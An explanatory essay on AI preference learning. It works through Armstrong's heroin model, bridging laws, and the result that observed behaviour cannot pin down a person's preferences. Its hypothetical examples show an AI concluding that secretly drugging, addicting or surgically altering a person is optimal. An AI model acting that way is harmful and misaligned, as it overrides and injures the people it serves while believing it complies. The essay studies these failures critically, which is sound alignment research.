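# How an AI that infers preferences from behaviour can come to endorse drugging or operating on the person

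## What a bridging law is and how an AI uses one to infer preferences

An AI that learns what a person wants from what the person does needs an assumption that connects behaviour to preferences. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this assumption a bridging law. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, published in May 2020, he claimed that under an ordinary bridging law, on which people know what they want and mostly act on it, the AI's optimal action is to drug the person with heroin. If the law also fails to specify who "the human" is, brain surgery on the person is optimal too.

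Armstrong uses "optimal" to mean only that the drugging plan scores highest by the standard the designers gave the AI. He does not suggest that anyone would welcome the result, or that the AI has malfunctioned.

The phrase "bridging law" comes from the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Ernest Nagel used "bridge laws" for statements that link the vocabulary of one theory to that of another, so that the first theory follows from the second, as the gas laws might follow from statistical mechanics. Armstrong uses a bridging law to get from facts about behaviour to claims about preference.

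### Rewards, policies and assistance games

A reward function gives each outcome a number measuring how good it is. In this debate the numbers usually represent the preferences of one person, called H in the literature. A policy is what an agent would do in every situation it could meet, including those that never arise. An agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to, so it ranks policies by expected return, which is the total reward a policy would bring, averaged over everything the agent is unsure of. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

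Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out a problem with using IRL to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not then want coffee for itself. The paper therefore gives the robot the fixed goal of maximising the human's reward and has it learn what that reward is.

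The model is a game between a human and a robot. A parameter θ, which stays fixed throughout the game, determines the human's reward function. The human knows the value of θ, but the robot does not. Both know the prior, which is the probability of each possible value of θ before any evidence comes in. They act step by step, observe each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward. Each human action lets the robot update the prior to a revised set of probabilities, called the posterior.

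Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and many researchers now call it an "assistance game". It has moved some way beyond toy problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits a system called AssistanceZero with the first scalable method for solving such games, in a Minecraft environment with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

An assistance game contains only half a bridging law. It stipulates that the human, H, knows their own reward function, but it allows almost any policy for how H acts on that knowledge. The robot cannot learn without assuming a particular policy, so the designer has to supply one. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the robot's update depends on the entire human policy, because the policy determines how likely each action was.

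### The noisily rational person

Designers most often supply a person who picks better options more often than worse ones and whose mistakes are random. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. If $V_R(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under reward function $R$, the probability that H chooses $a$ is

$$P(a \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, V_R(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, V_R(a'))}$$

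or, more briefly, $P(a \mid R) \propto \exp(\beta\, V_R(a))$. The sum runs over all the options H had. The number β measures how reliably H picks the better one: at zero H chooses at random, and as β grows H almost never errs.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that this one formula can cover a wide range of human signals, from demonstrations and spoken instructions to switching a robot off. Companies also use it when they train language models, which they do partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the noisily rational formula as the standard model of those choices, typically with a single fixed β for every annotator and comparison.

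For example, suppose H goes to a restaurant that serves two dishes, Sichuan hot pot and noodles. The AI considers two reward functions, one in which hot pot is worth 1 and noodles 0, and one in which the values are swapped. Its prior gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 2. By the formula, a hot pot lover orders hot pot with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88, and a noodle lover orders it with probability of about 0.12.

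H orders hot pot. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(\text{likes hot pot} \mid \text{order}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

A second order of hot pot raises the figure to 98%. If H has noodles on the third visit, the figure falls back to 88%. If the AI has to order for H after the first visit, it expects a reward of 0.88 from hot pot and 0.12 from noodles, so it orders hot pot.

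If β is 5, a single order makes the AI 99.3% sure of H's preference, even if H merely pointed at the wrong line of the menu. In this example, setting β too high is worse than setting it too low, which only slows the AI down. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inference.

### Why a prior needs a rule for updating it

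When Armstrong raised problems with preference learning, people often replied that the AI should simply start with a prior over human preferences and update it. He came to think that the prior was of little use and that almost the whole problem was in updating it.

We can see why in the restaurant example by keeping the prior at 50% and the observation at one order of hot pot, and changing only the assumption about how H chooses.

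| Assumption about H | Chance that a hot pot lover orders it | Chance that a noodle lover orders it | Posterior that H likes hot pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Tends to pick the worse option | 0.12 | 0.88 | 12% |

From the same prior and the same dinner order, the AI can reach three different conclusions, depending on which assumption it makes. The last assumption seems implausible for a dinner order, but less so for someone who has resolved to quit smoking and then buys another packet of cigarettes.

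Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the point formally. They call the map from a person's reward function to their behaviour a planner, and they put all the person's biases and errors into it. To update on a policy π, the AI needs to know how likely that policy is under each reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

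The sum runs over possible planners $p$, so the left-hand side is undefined without the probabilities $P(p)$, even if the prior over rewards is well chosen.

Armstrong's own restaurant example is less artificial than the table. Someone orders the hot pot, eats it, praises it, recommends it to friends and later goes back to order it again. That is good evidence that they like the dish. But if the diner owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and occasionally cooks the hot pot himself, the same orders and compliments are very weak evidence that they like it. The same doubt arises if the restaurant belongs to the diner's boss or probation officer, or, for subtly different reasons, to their child or lover.

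An AI that knows about the mobster can include him in the calculation. Suppose pleasing him is worth 5 to H, whatever H thinks of the food. A hot pot lover then values the hot pot at 6 and the noodles at 0, while a noodle lover values them at 5 and 1. Both order the hot pot more than 99.9% of the time, so seeing H order it raises the AI's probability that H prefers hot pot only from 50% to 50.01%. An AI that didn't know about the debt would raise it to 88%. It would be right that H is noisily rational but wrong about what H was choosing between.

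Some of what the AI lacks here is factual information it could find out, such as who owes money to whom. The case of the child's restaurant is harder. If H enjoys the hot pot because their daughter made it, even a complete record of H's dinners would not settle whether H likes the hot pot, because that depends on what counts as liking.

### Armstrong's three laws

Armstrong starts from the law he finds in CIRL, which is that H knows their true reward function and is noisily rational. Once someone has picked a β, this law gives every possible action a probability, so the restaurant calculations can be done. But the law is false, because people err in consistent directions. Horter and colleagues illustrate this with the Linda problem, an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism, and judge whether she is more likely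 to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely than the first.

An AI that uses a fixed β treats an error like that as random noise. But a bias pushes the same way each time, so it doesn't cancel out over many observations as random slips do. Suppose H prefers noodles but orders hot pot on five visits in a row, only because it is at the top of the menu. Using the noisily rational formula with β at 2, the AI becomes more than 99.99% sure that H prefers hot pot.

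A bridging law is misspecified if it is definite but false, and Armstrong thinks the heroin plan wins under this kind of law. A person on heroin will ask for more. If the AI assumes that people know what they want, it should interpret that request much as it interpreted the order for hot pot.

Armstrong's next candidate drops the assumption that H has perfect self-knowledge. Instead, H has a noisy impression of their true reward function and is noisily rational. This seems closer to a real diner, who is still finding out which dishes they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar law. Its learner chooses noisily based on an estimate of its own reward, and the estimate improves, in that the learner's total error over $T$ steps must grow more slowly than $T$. On that assumption, an observer who tracks how often the learner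 takes each action can recover the reward function with an average error that shrinks towards zero.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied learners whose average performance approaches the best possible over time. The observer can then work out which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others.

So the inference can still work when people are ignorant of themselves, provided that ignorance fades. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who stays wrong about themselves year after year. Armstrong objects more bluntly that neither "noisy" statement is true of people, and that with almost any prior, preference learning built on this law "will come to a bad end".

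He asserts that last part without proving it, and the research on misspecified laws is more mixed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* found that a noisily rational model can approximate many known biases if the AI also learns β from the data. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which errors the standard laws tolerate. They tolerate some, but even a mild mistake about how steeply H discounts the future can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

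Armstrong would like to write down the bridging law that H has an imperfect impression of their true reward function and is biased. He grants that this law is true, but calls it "massively underdefined" because it doesn't specify how H's impression is imperfect, which biases H has, or what counts as H as opposed to some surgically altered replacement.

In the hot pot example, the AI needs the probability that a biased noodle lover orders hot pot. Knowing only that the person is biased does not give it that probability, so it cannot get past the first step of the calculation.

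Armstrong's suggestion for filling the gap is a joint prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of a reward function and a policy. Say the AI starts with these:

- H likes hot pot and regularly orders it: 40%
- H likes hot pot and does not: 10%
- H prefers noodles but regularly orders hot pot: 15%
- H prefers noodles and does not: 35%

When the AI learns that H regularly orders hot pot, it discards the second and fourth lines and rescales the other two. The probability that H likes hot pot is now 40/55, or 73%. The AI needs no separate rule for updating, because the 15% already reflects how common it is for people to order what they do not like, though somebody had to supply that figure.

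Skalse and Abate use the term "behavioural model" for what Armstrong calls a bridging law. They expect every such model to be misspecified in practice, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would require solving much of psychology. They distinguish this problem from partial identifiability, which arises even when the law is true and complete. For example, a diner who values the two dishes at 1 and 0 behaves exactly like one who values them at 11 and 10, so an AI cannot tell them apart by observation. This particular ambiguity is harmless because both diners prefer the same dish.

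An underdefined law causes harm less directly than a misspecified one, which an AI can apply as it stands to get a confident wrong answer. Before an AI can apply an underdefined law, a programmer must fill the gap deliberately or a default in the code must fill it unnoticed, and whatever fills it may also be false. One law can have both defects. For example, "H knows their true reward function and is noisily rational" is definite but wrong about how H behaves. If the law doesn't also specify who H is, the person who wakes up after the brain surgery may also count as H, and the AI can satisfy that person's preferences instead of the original person's.

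## A worked example: an AI that gives a person heroin against their will

Armstrong worked out the heroin case with numbers in *Heroin model* in 2016, four years before he called drugging the person optimal. He wrote it after finding in a conversation that people weren't following his points about AI manipulating what it learns. In the model, as in an assistance game, the AI treats H's reward function as a fixed fact about H that its actions can't change.

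### The set-up

The AI chooses once whether to force heroin on H. H then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, is indifferent to it, avoids it or strongly avoids it. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but the AI can use them to infer what H wants.

Armstrong stipulates that H will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on H, and will moderately avoid heroin if the AI doesn't.

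The AI does not know H's reward function. Armstrong writes the candidates as $U$, with a sign for how H feels about heroin:

| What H wants | Reward if the AI forces heroin | Reward if the AI refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers heroin, $U(++)$ | 2 | −2 |
| Prefers heroin, $U(+)$ | 1 | −1 |
| Indifferent, $U(0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers to avoid heroin, $U(-)$ | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly prefers to avoid heroin, $U(--)$ | −2 | 2 |

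The AI also considers compound preferences, which depend on whether it forced heroin on the person. Someone with $U(++,-)$ strongly prefers heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. The reward for forcing comes from the $U(++)$ row of the table and the reward for refraining from the $U(-)$ row, so forcing is worth 2 and refraining is worth 1. Of the 25 possible pairs, five repeat a simple preference (for example, $U(-,-)$ is just $U(-)$), which leaves 20 new ones.

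Armstrong uses the simplest bridging law available, that H is rational and so acts on their preferences without error. Someone with $U(++)$ always seeks heroin strongly. Someone with $U(++,-)$ seeks it strongly after the AI has forced it on them and mildly avoids it otherwise.

### What the AI does before and after it learns about people

Armstrong starts the AI off sensibly. Simple preferences get more prior probability than compound ones, and the AI has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad, so $U(-)$ and $U(--)$ get 45% each. The other 23 reward functions share the remaining 10%. It doesn't matter how they share it, because we can assume the worst case, in which all of it goes to $U(++)$, and still bound the two scores:

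$$E(\text{force}) < 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15$$

$$E(\text{refrain}) > 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15$$

The AI refrains, as anyone would hope.

Now suppose that before choosing, the AI learns all about people and can correctly predict both of H's reactions. It then looks for a reward function that would make a rational person react in those two ways. With $U(-)$, H would keep avoiding heroin after a forced dose, and with $U(++)$, H would seek heroin without any prompting. H will do neither, and of the 25 candidates only $U(++,-)$ fits both reactions.

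The rationality law gives the other 24 reward functions a likelihood of zero, so Bayes' rule moves all the probability to $U(++,-)$, however little it had before. (If the 23 reward functions had shared their 10% evenly, $U(++,-)$ would have started at 0.4%.) Forcing heroin on H now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI forces it.

The designers' warning that heroin is bad gave H no lasting protection. Even if they had put 99.99% of the prior on $U(-)$ and $U(--)$, the AI would have reached the same conclusion, because the law ruled out both hypotheses and a high prior could not change that.

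Armstrong's first lesson is that the AI behaved worse because it had become better at predicting H. It predicted H's actions correctly but misread what they showed about H's preferences. It could not find this error by watching H, because whatever H does is rational under some set of preferences.

His second lesson is that, by its own model, the AI has not influenced what H wants. H had $U(++,-)$ all along and would still have it if the AI had refrained. The AI only chose the circumstances in which this fixed preference yields more utility. Most of us would say that the heroin overrode what H wanted, but the AI's model cannot represent this. An instruction never to change H's preferences would therefore not stop the AI from forcing heroin on H, because doing so complies with the instruction under the AI's model.

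A year later Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their Occam's razor paper, gave this second lesson a formal shape. They imagine an AI that can override a person's behaviour, by propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery, and they ask which combinations of planner and reward function fit what the person then does. In the terms of the heroin example, three do:

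- H is rational throughout and has $U(++,-)$.
- H has $U(-)$ and is rational until the AI forces the heroin, which then takes over H's behaviour.
- H has $U(++,-)$, and the heroin takes over H's behaviour but happens to push H into exactly what H wanted anyway.

An AI can rule out only a fourth combination, in which H is rational throughout and has $U(-)$, because H would then not seek heroin after a forced dose.

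Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to determine when an AI has overridden someone. Regret is the reward that a choice loses compared with the best choice available. If H has $U(-)$, forcing heroin scores −1 when H could have had 1, a regret of 2. If H has $U(++,-)$, forcing heroin has no regret and refraining has a regret of 1. An AI that believes H has $U(++,-)$ would therefore count leaving H alone as a failure to satisfy H's preferences. They also mention a milder case that may already happen, in which a machine learning system shows people manipulative ads and naively concludes from their purchases that they really like the product.

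### Taking the ingredients away

The AI needed accurate predictions, the rationality law and compound preferences to reach its decision. We can see what each contributes by removing it. The figures in this part extend Armstrong's model and are not his own. They assume that the 23 less likely reward functions share their 10% probability evenly.

First, the predictions. The AI needs only one of the two it made:

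| What the AI can predict | Forcing scores | Refraining scores | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reaction | −1.34 | 1.34 | refrains |
| Without a forced dose, H mildly avoids heroin | −0.95 | 1 | refrains |
| After a forced dose, H desperately seeks more | 2 | 0 | forces |
| Both reactions | 2 | 1 | forces |

If the AI knows only how H reacts to a forced dose, five reward functions remain possible, from $U(++)$ to $U(++,--)$. Forcing the dose is worth 2 under all of them, and refraining is never worth more. This one fact about addiction is therefore enough for the AI to rate forcing at least as highly as refraining, even without complete knowledge of people.

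In the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong agreed that an AI that can't yet predict heroin's effect on H would give H some as a test, conclude that H loves it, and supply more.

The 2016 model has no second turn, so a test would be pointless. Even with more turns, the AI's prior would count against testing. If the AI has left H alone once and seen H mildly avoid heroin, a test dose would lower its expected reward by nearly 2. The dose would have a 0.9% chance of revealing that H has $U(++,-)$, which would gain the AI 1 on every later turn. The test therefore raises total expected reward only if the AI expects to make the same choice more than 200 times, though an AI that looks after someone for years might well expect that.

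The next change is to the rationality law. If the AI assumes instead that people respond at random, it learns nothing from H's reactions and refrains, as it did at the start. It also refrains, with scores of −0.95 and 1, if it makes the correction Armstrong would make and assumes that anyone will seek more heroin after a forced dose, whatever they wanted before.

A smaller change to the law, allowing for random error, only briefly delays the forced heroin. Suppose H gives the response that matches their preference 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, which is a simple version of the noisily rational person. The AI has records of H's earlier behaviour. With one record of each reaction, it infers that H probably has $U(-)$ and made one error, so it refrains (forcing scores −0.20 and refraining 0.98). With two records of each, repeated error becomes a less likely explanation,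 so the AI gives $U(++,-)$ a probability of 92% and forces the heroin (forcing scores 1.77 and refraining 1.00).

The remaining case is compound preferences. If the AI considers only the five simple reward functions and H is perfectly rational, none of them fits H's behaviour. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, so the AI has no score for either action, and what it does depends on how the code was written.

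If H can slip as before, the AI must treat one of the two reactions as repeated slips. With equally many records of each, it still gives $U(-)$, which had the larger prior, more than 90% probability, so it does not force the heroin. But one extra record of H seeking heroin after a forced dose moves over 70% of the probability to $U(++)$, and the AI then forces the heroin. So the bad result does not require compound preferences. Without them, the AI can still conclude that H simply loves heroin, depending on which reaction it has seen more often.

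Banning compound preferences would also make the AI worse at ordinary tasks. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, for example. A commenter on *Heroin model* replaced the heroin with a sock: the AI gives H one sock, and H goes looking for another. As with the heroin, H now wants something because of what the AI did, but most of us would find this acceptable. The AI cannot distinguish the two cases by the pattern of H's behaviour, so to treat them differently it needs more information about which changes in a person are acceptable.

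In the heroin model, the AI must also be fairly sure that the person has the compound preference $U(++,-)$ before it will force heroin on them. If its only other hypothesis is $U(-)$, the compound preference must have a probability above two thirds. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a much lower probability can be enough when the AI can choose what the person will want afterwards.

Their AI can turn H into someone who perfectly pursues any reward function $R^a$ that the AI picks. It gives only a small probability ε to the hypothesis that $R^a$ would then be what H really wants. With probability 1 − ε, H's real reward function is still the ordinary one, $R$. If H is rational, leaving H alone brings the best that H can do by $R$, written $V^*_R$. Overriding H brings

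$$\epsilon\, V^*_{R^a} + (1-\epsilon)\, V_R^{\pi^a}$$

The first term contains the reward that the remade H earns under the new reward function, and the second contains the reward that the same behaviour, $\pi^a$, earns under the old one. To make the total large, the AI should look for a new preference that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old one.

Suppose H can earn at most 10 by their ordinary preferences, the remade H still earns 9.5 by them, and the new preference yields 100. At ε = 1%, overriding H scores 1 + 9.4 = 10.4, which beats 10. The AI would remake H because of a hypothesis it considers 99% likely to be false. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance that God exists is supposed to justify belief because the reward would be so great.

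If H is not fully rational, the AI can gain without relying on the unlikely outcome, by changing H into someone who pursues H's existing preferences perfectly.

### Does craving heroin show that having it is good?

Some commenters on *Heroin model* thought Armstrong had blamed the wrong thing. One asked readers to imagine a drug that does nothing except relieve its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. A perfectly rational person would avoid this drug, but if someone forced a first dose on them, they would seek more to avoid withdrawal.

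H behaves in exactly this way, so H could be a rational person for whom the forced dose is a disaster. The AI should at least have considered that possibility, but it couldn't, because none of the 25 reward functions describes such a person. Whenever H desperately seeks heroin after a forced dose, the table gives the forced dose a reward of 2. Armstrong said that the AI's key mistake was to assume that H is rational, and another commenter replied that they could not see how H was irrational in the first place. Staying off heroin unless you are already addicted seems quite reasonable.

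Armstrong explained that he had first set up the model so that the AI would estimate the size of a reward from how hard H then pursued it. A commenter asked why the pursuit should be evidence that having heroin is good, when it could equally be evidence that going without is bad. Armstrong agreed this was a good point.

The same commenter had already put the objection in a more general form. H chooses how to respond to the AI's action but never chooses the action itself. If H has the compound preference "if the AI gives me heroin, $U_1$; otherwise, $U_2$", subtracting 1,000 from $U_1$ would not change H's behaviour, but the AI would usually give H heroin under the original preference and not under the altered one. The commenter concluded that the AI's behaviour in the model is undefined, because its prior could lead it to learn either preference.

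With Armstrong's numbers a much smaller subtraction is enough. The calculation that follows is neither his nor the commenter's. Subtract 3 from every reward that H can get after a forced dose, in all 25 reward functions, and leave the rewards for refraining as they were. After a forced dose H still has the same five responses to choose from. Each has lost the same 3, so whichever was best before is still best. H's behaviour doesn't change, and $U(++,-)$ is still the only reward function that fits it. But the AI's ranking of its own two actions reverses:

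| Rewards after a forced dose | Forcing scores | Refraining scores | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Armstrong set them | 2 | 1 | forces |
| With 3 subtracted | −1 | 1 | refrains |

Any subtraction larger than 1 would have done it. If we add to the rewards instead, the AI becomes keener to force the heroin.

So the result depends on a convention as well as on the rationality law. Armstrong gives an indifferent person a reward of 0 whether or not the AI forces heroin on them, and he counts up and down from there in both cases. This scale seems natural, but nothing H does in the model favours either it or the version with 3 subtracted. The objection is therefore weaker than it may look, but an AI with this bridging law is still safe only if its designers happened to choose a convention that makes it safe.

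Like the extra 10 that the diner could put on both dishes, the 3 has no effect on H's behaviour, since H loses it whatever H does after the forced dose. But the 3 does matter to the AI's choice, because the AI can avoid the loss by not forcing the dose.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) treat two reward functions as equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. By that test, Armstrong's version of $U(++,-)$ and the version with 3 subtracted are different. If H could decide whether the AI forces heroin on them, a rational H would choose the heroin under Armstrong's version and refuse it under the other. The only reason the AI can't tell the two apart in the heroin model is that H never gets to make that decision there.

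The commenter proposed giving H something close to it. Suppose some event X happens whenever the AI administers heroin, and H can help or hinder X. If H tries to bring X about, the AI can conclude that H is better off with the heroin. If H tries to prevent X, the AI can conclude that H is better off without it. If H does neither, the AI should set its scale so the two outcomes are equally good, which leaves it no incentive to affect X.

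This would probably be enough for the case in the model's title, since people who mildly avoid heroin also tend to fight off someone who comes at them with a needle. It would give less protection to someone whose drink the AI has spiked. They don't know what is in the glass, so they do nothing to prevent it, and the AI concludes that the two outcomes are equal. It is then indifferent to drugging them, so any small side benefit could lead it to do so.

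Armstrong and the commenter also disagreed about how to describe the AI's behaviour. Armstrong said it behaves as if it were making H's preferences easier to satisfy. The commenter replied that an AI with that aim would do something stranger, such as making H want the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second, which it already is. Addicts, by contrast, may demand twice as much heroin as the AI can provide. In the model, the AI makes H seek a reward strongly, which is a different technical problem even if H ends up no better off.

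Armstrong answered that heroin was only a first step. Once H was addicted, the AI could ask whether H's true reward function was some function $r$, and offer heroin if H said yes. A rational person would not misreport everything they care about for one dose, so an AI that assumes H is rational would believe the answer. The AI could do this with any $r$ it chose. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would have a visible flaw, most likely because the AI could not tell $r$ from $r - 1000$, but admitted that it was hard to say exactly how without seeing the mathematics.

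## Why observing more behaviour does not correct the law

In the heroin model, the AI could predict both of H's reactions perfectly but still got H's preferences wrong. Observing more of H's behaviour would not be enough to correct this. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete account of what a person would do in every possible situation fits any preferences at all, unless the AI assumes something about how the person turns preferences into actions.

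### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person H as a pair $(p, R)$ of a planner and a reward function, which is compatible with an observed policy π if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the AI knows H's whole policy and how the environment works. Further observation is then pointless, because the AI can already predict everything H will do and only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

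Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. If π is H's policy, this planner produces H's actual behaviour whether H loves hot pot, loves noodles or wants to go hungry, so the behaviour does not restrict $R$.

Armstrong and Mindermann pick out three especially simple pairs, which they call degenerate. Each of them fits any policy, including that of a diner who always orders hot pot:

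| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What the AI concludes about the diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever H does in each situation, 0 for anything else | H wants hot pot, and wants every slip and bad habit as well |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever H does, 0 for anything else | H hates hot pot and always does the worst thing available |
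| Indifferent | Returns H's actual policy, whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere | H wants nothing at all |

Any sensible pair also has a mirror image, $(-p, -R)$, in which H wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it backwards. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour.

IRL researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards. Amin and Singh showed that much of this ambiguity goes away if the AI can watch a rational person in enough different environments. This doesn't work for a person who isn't rational, because they may make mistakes in all of those environments.

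Much of the recent work concerns the ambiguity that remains when the bridging law is true. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find the same ambiguity in IRL and in a branch of econometrics that also assumes people maximise expected reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the observer can recover rewards only up to a transformation called potential shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to more general environments.

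Potential shaping attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight H gives to a reward one step later. Over a whole course of action these changes cancel out, apart from the number attached to the starting point. H's ranking of their own policies stays the same, so the ambiguity is usually harmless. An exception is the subtraction of 3 in the heroin model, which is potential shaping with Φ equal to 3 in the situation after the forced dose.

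Researchers who mainly need good predictions can accept this ambiguity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) presents a method for finding a reward function that leads to approximately the same behaviour, rather than the exact reward function. IRL can also be very useful where people are fairly good at getting what they want. Rawat and Rust describe a system trained on 110 million Google Maps trips that improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. But the indifferent pair would have predicted every trip perfectly, and an AI that believed it would have had no reason to suggest one route over another.

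Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an AI could do if it picked the wrong pair. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Let $M$ be the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is largest. Suppose the AI's policy falls short of the best by $x$ under this function. If H's real reward function is the exact reverse, the worst policy becomes the best and the AI falls short by $M - x$. The two losses add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more.

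This is a bound on the worst case, so it does not mean that an AI with a reasonable guess about people will usually do this badly. But an AI with no assumptions about planners has no reason to think the worst case unlikely, because the reversed reward function fits all the behaviour it has seen.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Theorems of this kind usually stop being an obstacle once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong at first thought that preferring simplicity might work here too. The standard measure of an object's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

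The fully rational pair is at most a few lines of code longer than the simplest pair that fits H's behaviour. A short piece of code can apply the simplest pair's planner to its reward function to get H's policy. Another can turn that policy into the fully rational pair, which has a reward function that gives 1 to the action H would take and 0 to every other, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The other two degenerate pairs are also at most a few lines longer, and the mirror image of a sensible pair needs only two extra minus signs.

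Armstrong and Mindermann assume here that the programming language is a reasonable one. Somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0". The correct pair would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had built the answer into the language. They also considered counting a program's running time along with its length, and found that the problem remains. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats H as indifferent in half of all situations and as fully rational in the rest.

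Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of code halves a hypothesis's probability, so a degenerate pair only 20 bits longer than the sensible one would be about a million times less likely. To show that simplicity misleads the AI, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but state it only as a conjecture.

The paper's main reason is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this bias is in each case. The policy alone doesn't show how much of the price comes from bias and how much from a taste for chocolate. People also disagree about what is rational, both between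 and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

One critic replied that the argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, which nobody doubted, but not that anything simpler generates the same behaviour. The critic added that the argument would work equally well against physics. We could describe the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that ever happens, or by a starting state that contains all of history and a law that does nothing. Yet few people conclude that physicists cannot use simplicity to find the laws of nature.

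Armstrong answered that a couple of bits would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as degenerate would take their place. By the time the AI had enough information to exclude those too, somebody would have specified the right pair by hand. He also pointed to the mirror image of the sensible pair, which is about as simple as the original, however complex that is. A few bits might still favour the sensible pair over its mirror image, but his result doesn't guarantee that they would.

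Another participant replied that simple laws probably do drive the physical world, but that it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads and spent their lives maximising it. If they don't, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide into a planner and a reward function. I find this the more persuasive reply because it does not depend on the conjecture.

### A feast or heroin

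Armstrong applied planners and rewards to a case much like the heroin model. In his case, an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin or leave them alone. If it injects them, they go on to choose more heroin; otherwise, they choose a massive feast.

He considers three reward functions. The first measures pleasure and assigns 1 to heroin and 1/3 to the feast. The second measures enjoyment, which he defines as pleasure that people would commonly endorse as genuine, and assigns 1/2 to the feast and 0 to heroin. The third is a compound preference he calls "twisted", which counts pleasure if the AI has injected the person and enjoyment if it hasn't.

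He also considers two planners, one fully rational and the other rational until the injection, after which the person takes heroin regardless of what they want.

Simple pleasure fits neither planner, because someone who cared only about pleasure would choose heroin without the injection too. Enjoyment doesn't fit the fully rational planner, because a rational person who cared about enjoyment would choose the feast even after the injection. The other three combinations all fit:

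| Planner | Reward function | Injecting scores | Refraining scores | The AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Twisted | 1 | 1/2 | injects |
| Heroin takes over | Twisted | 1 | 1/2 | injects |
| Heroin takes over | Enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 | refrains |

The same three explanations fitted H's behaviour in the heroin model. Most of us would choose the one in the third row. But all three predict the same choices, so the AI cannot find out which is right by injecting more people or leaving more people alone.

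Here too Armstrong uses regret to measure how far the AI has overridden someone's preferences, but he compares only the choices that the person has after the AI's action $A$:

$$V^*(R \mid A) - V^{\pi}(R \mid A)$$

The first term is the most reward the person could get after $A$, according to their own reward function $R$. The second is the reward from the choice they actually make. In the third row, an injected person could still have had the feast, worth 1/2, but takes heroin, worth 0. The injection therefore overrides their preferences by 1/2. In the first two rows, the injected person takes heroin, which is the best option according to the twisted reward function, so the measure is 0.

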